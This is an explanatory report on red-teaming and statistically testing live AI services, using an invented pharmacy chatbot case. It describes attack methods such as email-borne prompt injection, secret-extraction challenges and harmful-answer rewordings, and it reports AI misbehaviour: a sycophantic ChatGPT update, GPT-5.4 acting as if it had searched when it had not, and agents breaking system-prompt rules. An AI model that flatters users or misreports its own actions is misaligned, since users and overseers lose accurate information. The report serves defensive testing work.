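# Rapid safety testing of live AI services, and who answers for what they say

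## The parts of a live AI service and one round of testing

A live AI service is a product that runs on an AI model and already has users, such as a shop's chatbot or an assistant that summarises email. The service includes the model's instructions, data sources, filters, interface and account rules as well as the model itself. It usually involves two firms. The developer trains the model and supplies access to it, and the deployer builds the service on that model and offers it to users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

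Firms look for dangerous faults in these services by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful or forbidden outputs so that someone can repair the failures. Red-teamers use safety tools, a loose term for software that tests, filters or monitors a service. A break-fix cycle is a series of repeated rounds of red-teaming and repair on the same system. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend such cycles in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft. They argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of these systems, so the realistic aim is to make them as hard to break as possible.

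Rapid safety testing draws on red teaming and iterative software development. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024), and computer security later adopted the practice of studying a system from the attacker's side. In iterative development, a team makes a small change, tests it, releases it and starts again. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a version for language-model applications with four phases (define, test, diagnose, fix), which are repeated after every change of prompt or model.

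Much red-teaming still happens only once, late in development. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming practice, practitioners described it as "the last pass", at a point where any finding means costly rework. Once a product is in use, faults expose real people to harm while testers are still looking for them, so a team may have to disable something before it understands the fault. But the team can also study real traffic, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that users often behave quite differently from what the builders assumed. A model upgrade between rounds can also make a service fail tests it passed at launch, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against treating red-teaming as a pre-launch checkbox.

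### Why a safe model does not make a safe service

A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a customer chatbot that runs on a rented model. A father asks it how much of a children's fever syrup to give his daughter, who needs 200 mg. The chain sells the syrup in two strengths, 100 mg per 5 ml and 200 mg per 5 ml. The chatbot answers "10 ml", which is correct for the weaker syrup. But the father has the stronger one at home, so he measures out 400 mg, twice the right dose.

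The error came from how the service's parts, which belong to different firms, worked together. The chain's search software had fetched the leaflet for the wrong strength, and the chain had instructed the model to keep answers short, so it did not ask which bottle the father had. The developer's safety tests would not normally flag anything the model did. Nobody attacked it, and it copied the figure accurately from a genuine leaflet.

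| Layer | In the invented pharmacy chatbot | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model | Developer |
| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's messages) | Tone, permitted topics, "answer briefly" | Deployer, sometimes on top of the developer's own instructions |
| Data sources | Patient leaflets, product list | Deployer |
| Filters (classifiers that block or flag unsafe inputs and outputs) | The supplier's standard filter, plus any the chain adds | Developer or cloud host builds the standard one; deployer adjusts it within limits |
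| Interface | Chat window, warnings, a button to reach a pharmacist | Deployer |
| Account rules | Who may use the chatbot, and when the chain blocks someone | Deployer for its customers; developer for the deployer's own access |

Microsoft, which rents out models through its cloud business, gives its customers a similar breakdown with three layers: platform, application and usage. It says that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, though the supplier may give the customer some controls as settings. This is a supplier's own account, and contracts can divide responsibility differently.

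There is decent experimental evidence that the data layer alone can undermine a model's safety training. Many services use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight models behaved markedly differently with documents, giving many more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Harmful documents explain only part of the increase, because the share was still 7.9% when all the retrieved paragraphs were harmless. In one case the model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others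 it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) controlled the documents more tightly and found more mixed results. The five open models it tested gave the most unsafe answers when one of the supplied articles contained the harmful information. Articles on the same topic without that information raised the rate for only some models, and random harmless articles produced the lowest rates. So extra text alone does not seem to make answers less safe. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. In the earlier study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless documents.

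Both experiments counted answers to questions that a service ought to refuse, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical advice out of their test altogether. Neither experiment measured the pharmacy's problem, which was that its service gave the father a bad answer to a question it should have answered. The experiments are still relevant to the pharmacy because they show that a test of the bare model is a poor guide to how it behaves once a deployer has attached a document library.

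Filters would probably not have saved him either. Microsoft's *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* (November 2024 version) lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as the risks its default filter blocks. "10 ml" is none of these. The same page tells customers to do their own testing in all cases. Filters are also sensitive to the documents around a question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that harmless Wikipedia text pushed filters towards a verdict of "safe", which cut false alarms on safe questions but made them miss some unsafe content.

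Services that can act as well as talk have more ways to go wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that could let a specially written email expose a user's private data without the user doing anything. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues from cases like this that testers should attack the product and its surroundings, because that is what users and attackers reach.

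### One round, from scope to monitoring

The pharmacy chain learns about the double dose when the father calls a branch. It switches off dosage answers that evening and starts a round of testing on a private copy of the service.

The testers first settle the scope. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to its possible causes. Here the harm is a customer taking the wrong amount of a medicine. Most of the people at risk are honest customers with ordinary questions, and a test made up only of clever attacks would miss them. The team then writes down what counts as a failure. An answer fails if it gives an amount without establishing the product's strength and the patient's age or weight, or if the amount differs from the leaflet. It also fails if it refuses a question whose answer is plainly in the leaflet. Testers call this over-refusal, and it may lead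 the customer to ask a less reliable source. Feffer and colleagues would have the team also record the exact version under test, the safeguards already in place and the level of risk the chain will accept before testing starts.

Then a pharmacist and a tester probe the service by hand. They repeat the father's question many times, since the same words can get different answers, and then change one detail at a time. They leave out the child's age, mention the strength three messages earlier, or ask about teaspoons. They save the retrieved leaflet with each reply. It helps to give each tester a set area to cover, because Feffer and colleagues found that testers short of time kept returning to risks where failures were easy to find and left others untested.

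Once the pharmacist has a handful of real failures, software can widen the search through automated red-teaming, in which a program, usually another language model, writes or varies the test inputs. Microsoft's team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that rewrites a starting question in many forms and can score the replies. For the pharmacy, it would produce versions with misspelt brand names, other languages, other ages and longer conversations. Newer tools choose each test based on the last result. In *CART* (2026), one component writes the challenge, a second is the system under test and a third judges the result. For every system where a comparison was possible, this adaptive search found more failures than replaying a fixed list. *CART* notes that its results do not estimate failure rates in real use, because a search aimed at weak spots will find them more often than customers do.

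A person or a program has to grade all these replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual automatic graders: keyword lists, trained classifiers, and language models prompted to act as judges. A keyword rule can catch a reply that names an amount but no strength, but it can't check whether the amount is right. Bullwinkel and colleagues found model judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and called in experts there. The pharmacy has an advantage because its leaflets contain reference answers. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave a model grader the expected answer, it agreed with human graders on 95–96% of 100 sampled replies. Those replies were not about dosage, so the pharmacist should still check a sample, and every reply that could have hurt someone.

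The team next groups the failures by cause, because fifty bad replies may come from only two faults. In the invented case, the team identifies three likely faults from the logs: the leaflet library files both syrups under one name, the system prompt leads the model to answer before asking the user questions, and the model occasionally confuses teaspoons with tablespoons even when it has the right leaflet.

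The chain should rank failures by severity before repairing any of them, and a raw count is a bad way to do that. The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial tests that produce a failure. Wang and colleagues show that this rate depends on how many failed attempts the tester includes. A tester who stops after one successful attack reports 100%, while one who adds 99 failed attempts reports 1% for the same product. The chain should rank a rare tenfold overdose above a common error that tells people to take a vitamin at the wrong time of day. It should also consider how many customers are likely to ask the question that triggers each error.

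Next, the product team fixes the problems the red team found. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks, and separate product teams have the resources to fix them. The pharmacy's engineers split the leaflet entries by strength and add an instruction to ask which bottle the customer has.

Two sets of tests follow. Regression tests are stored tests that the team reruns after each change to see whether an old failure has returned or a new one has appeared. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests so that later rounds can reuse them. In the example, these tests reveal a new problem: the chatbot now asks customers what strength of sticking plaster they bought. Held-out tests are ones that the engineers making the fix have not seen. A second pharmacist writes questions about other medicines sold in several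 strengths, and the engineers get only the result. Without that check, they might have fixed the chatbot's answers about only one syrup. The more tests there are, the more a clean result proves.

The chain then releases the repaired version to a small share of customers and watches for problems, though this step can miss some. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The company's prepared tests mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The pharmacy faces a worse form of the same problem, because a father who believes a wrong dose has no reason to click "thumbs down". So monitoring has to include a pharmacist who reads a sample of real dosage conversations, within whatever privacy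 rules apply, and a quick way for branches to report mistakes. Any problems they find become the starting point for the next round of testing.

### The repairs, from fastest to slowest

Teams often apply a quick repair to limit the harm and a slower one to remove the cause. The order below is rough, because a firm that keeps its old versions ready can roll back faster than it can correct a large document library.

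1. Switching off a feature can take minutes if the engineers have built a switch. The chain blocks dosage questions and shows a pharmacist's telephone number. It loses all the correct answers along with the wrong ones.
2. Editing the system prompt takes minutes to hours. Practitioners reach for it first; one told the researchers behind *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) that "if we could fix it with prompting, we did." OpenAI edited its prompt late on the Sunday when it recognised the sycophancy problem. The cost is that the new wording touches every conversation, and it may not hold. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that AI agents frequently break rules stated outright in the system prompt, even when no user is trying to trick them.
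3. Changing a filter means moving its threshold or adding a rule, such as blocking any reply that gives millilitres without a strength. An added filter can slow the service, and strict ones turn away good questions. The builders of *Carolina Guide* (2026), a university advice chatbot, found that valid questions hit a dead end when they happened to contain a forbidden term, and they had the system suggest permitted wordings instead.
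4. Correcting the source data takes hours or days, most of it a pharmacist's checking time. It cures only the faults that come from the data. For the mixed-up syrups it is the repair that removes the main cause.
5. Rollback returns the service to an earlier version. OpenAI's took about 24 hours, partly to avoid causing new problems on the way. Users lose whatever the newer version did better, and the older one helps only if it lacked the fault. The pharmacy can restore its own prompt and leaflets at will, but it can restore an old model only while the developer still offers it.
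6. Retraining a filter may take days or weeks. Someone has to collect and label examples, in this case replies that a pharmacist has marked right or wrong, and then check the new filter for fresh over-refusal.
7. Retraining the model is usually the slowest repair and normally lies in the developer's hands. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of it. It can work well: in *ARES* (2026), an automated repair experiment, the rate at which testers' software found weaknesses fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The paper warns that chasing the remainder typically makes a model overcautious. A retrained model can also behave differently in every other service that adopts it, which is a lot to ask of a developer when the trouble is two syrups filed under one name.

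## What a small number of tests can prove

After the repair, the pharmacy chain's testers put 300 customer questions to the chatbot, and the pharmacist finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the questions were a random sample of real conversations, the team can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If a share p of all conversations fail, the chance that n random conversations all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

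For the pharmacy, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The chain has 50,000 conversations a day, so it can't rule out 500 failures a day. The true figure may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one conversation in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 tests without a failure, far more than a pharmacist can read. A 95% confidence level is also fairly low when a failure could lead to an overdose. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on early medical trials, notes that researchers may want a different level. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the pharmacy's bound rises to about 1.5%.

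The rule has conditions that are easy to break in a live service. The tests must be independent random draws from the traffic the service will get, and questions from one week in flu season may not represent those asked in hay fever season. The service must also stay the same, so the count of tests restarts when the developer swaps the model. Someone must also notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update showed that user approval is no substitute for looking for failures.

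The team also has to set the number of tests in advance. Suppose it runs 300 tests, finds a failure, makes a repair that has no effect, and runs 300 new tests. If the true failure rate is 1%, each batch has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Over twenty batches, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 63%. A team that reports only that batch will claim a bound on the failure rate that its full set of tests doesn't support.

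### Why hand-picked attacks do not support the bound

The red-teamers may also have tried 300 attacks of their own, all of which failed. This is reassuring about those attacks, but the rule of three can't be used to turn it into a failure rate for ordinary customers. The bound applies only to the population the tests were sampled from, and attacks that someone thought up are not a random sample of any traffic.

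A model can misbehave far more often on prompts chosen to be difficult than it does in live use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of test with how OpenAI's ChatGPT models behaved after release. One used "Challenging Prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other replayed a random sample of past conversations up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 produced hateful content 11.7% of the time on the challenging prompts, but in only 11.4 of every 100,000 replies in live use, a rate about a thousand times lower.

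The hand-picked prompts could also make a model look too good. GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on them for extremism and for non-violent wrongdoing, but its live rates were 4.6 and 11.4 per 100,000. A few hundred random tests would usually find no cases at rates that low either. But a tester who sees 0.0% on prompts chosen for their difficulty could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

The challenging prompts were not much better at showing whether a problem was growing or shrinking. In 13 cases, the live rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The challenging prompts showed the correct direction in 7 of these cases, and the replayed traffic did so in 12. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because their extremism score was 0.0% for every model.

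Forecasts from replayed traffic can also be wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and this was 21 times more common in live use than the replay had predicted. Williams and colleagues attributed most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live one. Across all the behaviours they tracked for GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The pharmacy could still replay its own customers' questions, within its privacy rules, on a copy of the chatbot with the same leaflet search as the live one.

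A team can test risky topics more heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate without bias, provided it knows how each topic's share of the tests compares with its share of real traffic. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, weight each result by the topic's share of real traffic divided by its share of the tests. Suppose dosage questions make up 10% of the pharmacy's conversations but half of its 300 tests. If three dosage tests fail and nothing else does, the raw failure rate is 1%. Each failure gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the estimate for real traffic is 3 × 0.2/300, or 0.2%. The team can't weight an invented attack this way because its share of real traffic is unknown.

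### Repeated attempts and rare failures

A customer who gets an unhelpful answer may ask again, and an attacker certainly will. If each attempt has the same chance p of producing a bad answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, that chance is 18% over 10 attempts and about 87% over 100. Limiting how often one account can retry can therefore help as much as a better filter.

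The formula is wrong when some questions are much riskier than others. Suppose 2% of questions always get a bad answer and the rest never do. The average failure rate is still 2%, but someone who picks one question at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 2% chance of getting a bad answer, not the 87% the formula gives. Real services fall between this case and one where every question is equally risky. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each question its own failure chance and uses the spread of those chances to work out how risk grows with repeated attempts. The pharmacist should therefore ask many different questions and repeat some of them many times.

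In real models, repeating a question can expose harmful answers that a single test misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 plainly harmful questions, without any tricks to get round their training (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

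Small changes of wording mattered too. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. The worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that chance to 19%. A single test question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer the next customer who asks the same thing in other words.

Even without repeats, small risks add up across customers. If the conversations have failure chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably escape any test the pharmacy could afford, but at 50,000 conversations a day, it has a 39% chance of occurring at least once on any given day.

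In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such faults from small samples. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For each test question they measured the probability of a bad answer, even when the answer the model gave was fine. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and kept the ten highest. The highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they could extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger deployment.

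Misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes tried for misuse, that share fell to 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a pass/fail test with no failures would have given no forecast beyond the rule of three. The larger worry is that the method needs future questions to resemble the test questions, and they won't if attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. The forecasts also depend heavily on which questions happen to be the ten riskiest in the test.

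Measuring a tiny probability can require asking each question thousands of times. Angell and colleagues got a similar estimate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered a copy of the model to make it more willing to give harmful answers, collected those answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method requires the model's internal weights, which a pharmacy that rents its model doesn't have, so for closed models the developer would have to run the test.

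### Whether a repair worked

To judge a repair, the team runs the old and new versions on the same 200 questions. Failures fall from 12 to 4. Those totals hide what happened to individual questions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 186 | 2 |
| Old version failed | 10 | 2 |

The 188 questions that had the same result both times give no evidence about which version is better. Of the other 12, the repair fixed 10 and broke 2. If the repair made no difference, each of the 12 would be equally likely to be fixed or broken, like a coin toss. The chance of 2 or fewer heads in 12 tosses is (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096, or 1.9%. The team should double this to account for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, which gives p ≈ 0.04. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test.

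The repair probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than a drop from 12 failures to 4 suggests. If the pharmacist decides on review that one of the 10 repaired answers was never wrong, the split becomes 9 repairs to 2 new failures, and p rises to 0.07. The statistical test also treats all failures alike. If one of the two new failures is a tenfold overdose, the old version may well have been safer.

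To test a repair, the team needs to run the questions again on both the old and new versions. Some questions picked because they failed last week will pass this week by luck. For example, if 12 such questions each fail half the time, about six would pass on a rerun even if nobody had repaired anything.

The team should also settle its method before it sees the results. Williams and colleagues registered theirs in advance and compared their forecasts with the challenging prompts across nine kinds of content, using a similar exact test, which gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found mistakes in their inputs, and correcting them raised p to 0.047. That is still under the usual 0.05 threshold, but they said the corrected result should not count as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

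The engineers may have fitted the repair to these 200 questions, so the team still needs to test it on the second pharmacist's held-out questions. If the team runs 100 of those and all pass, and they are a fair sample of such questions, the rule of three puts the failure rate for that kind of question below 3%. Once the engineers use those 100 to tune the next repair, they are no longer held-out, so the chain needs a supply of new ones.

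### Mistakes by graders and filters

So far the pharmacist has judged every answer correctly. A busy service needs software to do most of the judging, and software misses some bad messages and flags some good ones. When bad messages are rare, the good messages it flags can far outnumber the bad ones it catches.

Suppose a filter checks 1 million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and misses 100, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, about 8%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of harmful messages, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is sπ/(sπ + f(1 − π)).

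Raising the share of harmful messages the filter catches from 90% to 95% increases the share of correct flags only slightly, from about 8% to just under 9%. Keeping detection at 90% but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it to 47%. A filter's score on a supplier's test set can also mislead. If 20% of the messages in that set are harmful, 96% of the original filter's flags will be correct. The pharmacy shouldn't block customers automatically based on that figure, because eleven out of twelve flagged messages in its own traffic would be innocent.

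Automatic graders distort failure rates in the same way, and there is a standard correction that dates back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the pharmacy's grader fails 6% of replies, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 2% of good replies, the corrected failure rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%.

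The team has to estimate the grader's error rates from replies that a person has labelled, and these estimates can be very uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how to include that uncertainty in the final figure. If the pharmacist's sample contains only 20 real failures and the grader catches 16, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The corrected failure rate then ranges from 7.4% down to 4.3%, before allowing for any other uncertainty.

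*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the grader barely separates good replies from bad. If the grader has a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the team divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten. The formula can also return a negative failure rate. When the correction is this unstable, the team needs a better grader or more human labels, because further calculation won't fix the estimate.

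The most tempting mistake is to trust a clean report from a weak grader. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that handle customers' transactions over several messages and found that the automatic grader caught only about a fifth of the types of failure that people had identified. The paper argues that a 0% failure rate from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. If the pharmacy knows its grader's detection rate s, it can divide the rule-of-three bound by s to get 3/(ns). If the grader flags none of 300 random replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.25% when the grader catches 80% of failures and 5% when it catches 20%.

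### Failures that nobody has found yet

The chain can also estimate how many kinds of failure it has missed by having two teams test the same service separately and comparing their lists. Suppose the first team finds 20 kinds of failure, the second finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the kinds that exist, its 15 are 30% of the total, so the total is 50. The teams have found 29 between them, which leaves about 21 undiscovered.

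Biologists use this method to count animals by catching, tagging and releasing them. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the formula, N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. It also notes that others have applied the method to software faults. The formula is biased for small samples. The paper's refined version gives 54 for the pharmacy, and another common correction gives 47 with a standard error of about 10, so "about 50" is a rough guide.

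The estimate is also probably too low. The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find the failures the first team found than any others. But the chain's testers may have had the same training, use the same attack software and think of the same tricks. If so, they will find the same easy failures, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. If both teams write only in English, a failure that appears only in Polish will be on neither list, and the estimate won't include it.

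Giving the teams different areas to cover has the opposite effect. With an overlap of only 2, the formula gives 150. Set areas help testers cover more ground but distort this calculation, so the chain would need to let both teams test the whole service for at least part of the round. The answer also depends on how finely people define a "type" of failure.

A different estimate works for random tests and needs only one team. The chance that the next test reveals something new is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. *STADS* (2018) applies this estimate to ordinary software. If 1,000 random pharmacy conversations contain eight types of failure that each appeared once, the next conversation has about a 0.8% chance of showing a new type.

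Li and colleagues turned this idea into an upper bound that stays valid even if the team checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is satisfied. They imagine a gambler betting that new types of failure have become rarer than some limit, say 1%. The gambler starts with £1. In the simplest version, each test without a new type of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each new type multiplies it by 0.01. If new types are more common than the limit, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so the team can stop testing when that happens. With no failures, reaching £20 takes about 300 tests, the same number the rule of three gives. The full method spreads the money over many sizes of bet and starting points, so one early failure doesn't ruin the gambler.

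The method can still require many tests. On records of real sessions with coding assistants, with a correct label available for every session, it needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%. A version that used an imperfect grader, with spot checks against the correct labels, needed only 896 of those labels but 8,943 sessions. That version suits a firm with plenty of traffic but few pharmacists to label it.

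None of these estimates measures how harmful a missed failure would be. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The pharmacy would reach 10 million conversations in about 200 days. For an error such as a tenfold overdose, the chain would do better to add a fixed rule that blocks any dose above the leaflet's maximum, and test that the rule works.

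## Experiments on human, automated and combined red-teaming

All these calculations require a set of tests. The pharmacy's testers might think of a few dozen good questions in a day. A language model can write thousands, though many will be useless. Since 2022, researchers have studied what people find by hand, what software finds, and what people find when they steer the software. They attacked different systems and counted different things, so it makes little sense to compare their headline figures directly.

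### 324 people against a chatbot

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) was a large early study that used only human attackers. Its 324 paid crowdworkers in the United States held short conversations with an AI assistant built by Anthropic and tried to get it to say harmful things. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the worse one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They made 38,961 attacks on twelve versions of the assistant, which differed in size and safety measures, and rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

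The study showed that a safety measure can look better in a fixed test than against people. Anthropic had earlier found that giving a model 14 sample conversations to imitate made it less toxic on a standard set of prompts. The crowdworkers found that version about as easy to attack as one with a single sample conversation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the standard prompts were less hostile than a person who adapts to each reply.

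The attacks were less varied than one might expect from the total. About 50 workers made about 80% of them. Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations, and some workers repeatedly filled in one insult template. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff could get offensive text by asking the model to play a malevolent character, but the published data contains no attacks of this type.

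People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the attacks, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.55 at best, when Ganguli and colleagues excluded the attackers' ratings and reduced the rest to pass or fail. The 35% could easily have been different with other judges.

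### People steering a model that writes tests

Earlier in 2022, Ribeiro and Lundberg of Microsoft introduced AdaTest in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (NLP is natural language processing). The tool divides the work between a person and a language model. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, takes about seven of them as examples and writes 25 to 150 similar ones. The software runs these on the target system and lists first the tests that fail or nearly fail. The user looks at only the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics. These become examples for the next batch, so the suggestions move towards the system's weak spots.

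One participant used AdaTest on a program that labels reviews as positive or negative. The program correctly treated "This is not good" as negative. Three suggestions later, the participant found that it labelled "I didn't think the eggs were very good" as positive with 94% confidence.

Ten experts tested this program and a text-completion model, GPT-2, for eight minutes per task. They used AdaTest for some tasks and, for others, CheckList, an older tool in which people write the tests and templates themselves. The order of the tools was random. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, the experts had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, by a single test.

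Another 24 people, none with a technical background, looked for inoffensive political statements that a commercial toxicity filter wrongly flagged. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed statements themselves and watched the score change. This comparison is weaker because everyone typed by hand for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, so practice may explain some of the gain.

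The political test also showed that GPT-3 could produce many variations on a political opinion, but testers who shared that opinion were better at picking out the ones their own side would post. Half the participants were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Ribeiro and Lundberg then asked other people whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They said yes about twice as often when the tester shared their politics.

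AdaTest gave users little control over what the model wrote next. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced a new version, AdaTest++, which added a box for plain-language requests, a map of the topics covered so far and a "not sure" verdict. Rastogi and colleagues also watched six experts in algorithmic bias at work and turned the experts' habits into reusable requests for less experienced testers.

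Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each, three on a commercial sentiment program and three on a GPT-3 question-answering bot. They found 0.83 failures a minute, across 26 topics. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing tests for the sentiment program and 64% for the bot, but many of the ideas came from the practitioners. One tried arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was lying nearby. Another noticed that the sentiment program marked neutral descriptions of stigmatised situations as negative, so they asked the model for sentences about people's criminal records and found eight failures.

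People also made errors of their own. Two participants who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the sums it got right, so their records made the fault look more consistent than it was. The study also had no comparison group. Participants found failures at a rate within the range of 0.6 to 2 a minute from earlier AdaTest studies, which had set easier tasks, so the rate isn't evidence that the added features helped people find more.

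### What the 214,271 attempts measured

The best-known figures in favour of automation come from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, most of which involved tricking a model into giving up a secret. They work at Dreadnode, which runs the site. They report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones.

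Those figures give the percentage of cases that ended in a solution, counting all of a user's attempts at one challenge as a single case. One automated attacker got the secret on its 614th try, which counts the same as getting it on the first. Only 1.97% of individual attempts worked.

Both groups had the same 30 challenges available, but users chose which ones to try and whether to automate. Automation might therefore look good only because its users picked easier challenges. The paper's table of results for each challenge implies that manual users would have solved about 48% if they had tried the challenges in the same proportions as automated users and kept their own solve rate on each. They actually solved almost exactly that share, so the choice of challenges explains very little of the gap between the groups.

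Differences in skill and effort could explain much more. Only about 5% of the cases involved automation, and people who can write an attack script are probably more expert and more determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had the same 1.97% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always do so. The challenges varied too much in difficulty for this calculation to be realistic, but it shows that the number of attempts could produce a large gap even if each automated attempt were no better than a manual one.

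The way Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions adds to the problem. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the automated label partly reflects persistence. They then used a classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious sessions. People who combined the two methods also went into the automated group. They solved 63.1% of their challenges, against 76.9% for those who only automated. The gap is poor evidence that human effort got in the way, because some people who combined methods may have turned to software only after failing by hand.

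When manual attackers did succeed, they were usually quicker than automated ones, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Mulla and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since few people would write a script for something they can solve in a minute or two.

None of these figures measures the variety or severity of the faults. Everyone who solves a challenge gets the same secret, and an embarrassing leak would count as much as a dangerous one. The results do suggest that a firm shouldn't assume its service is safe just because a few people failed to break it in an afternoon.

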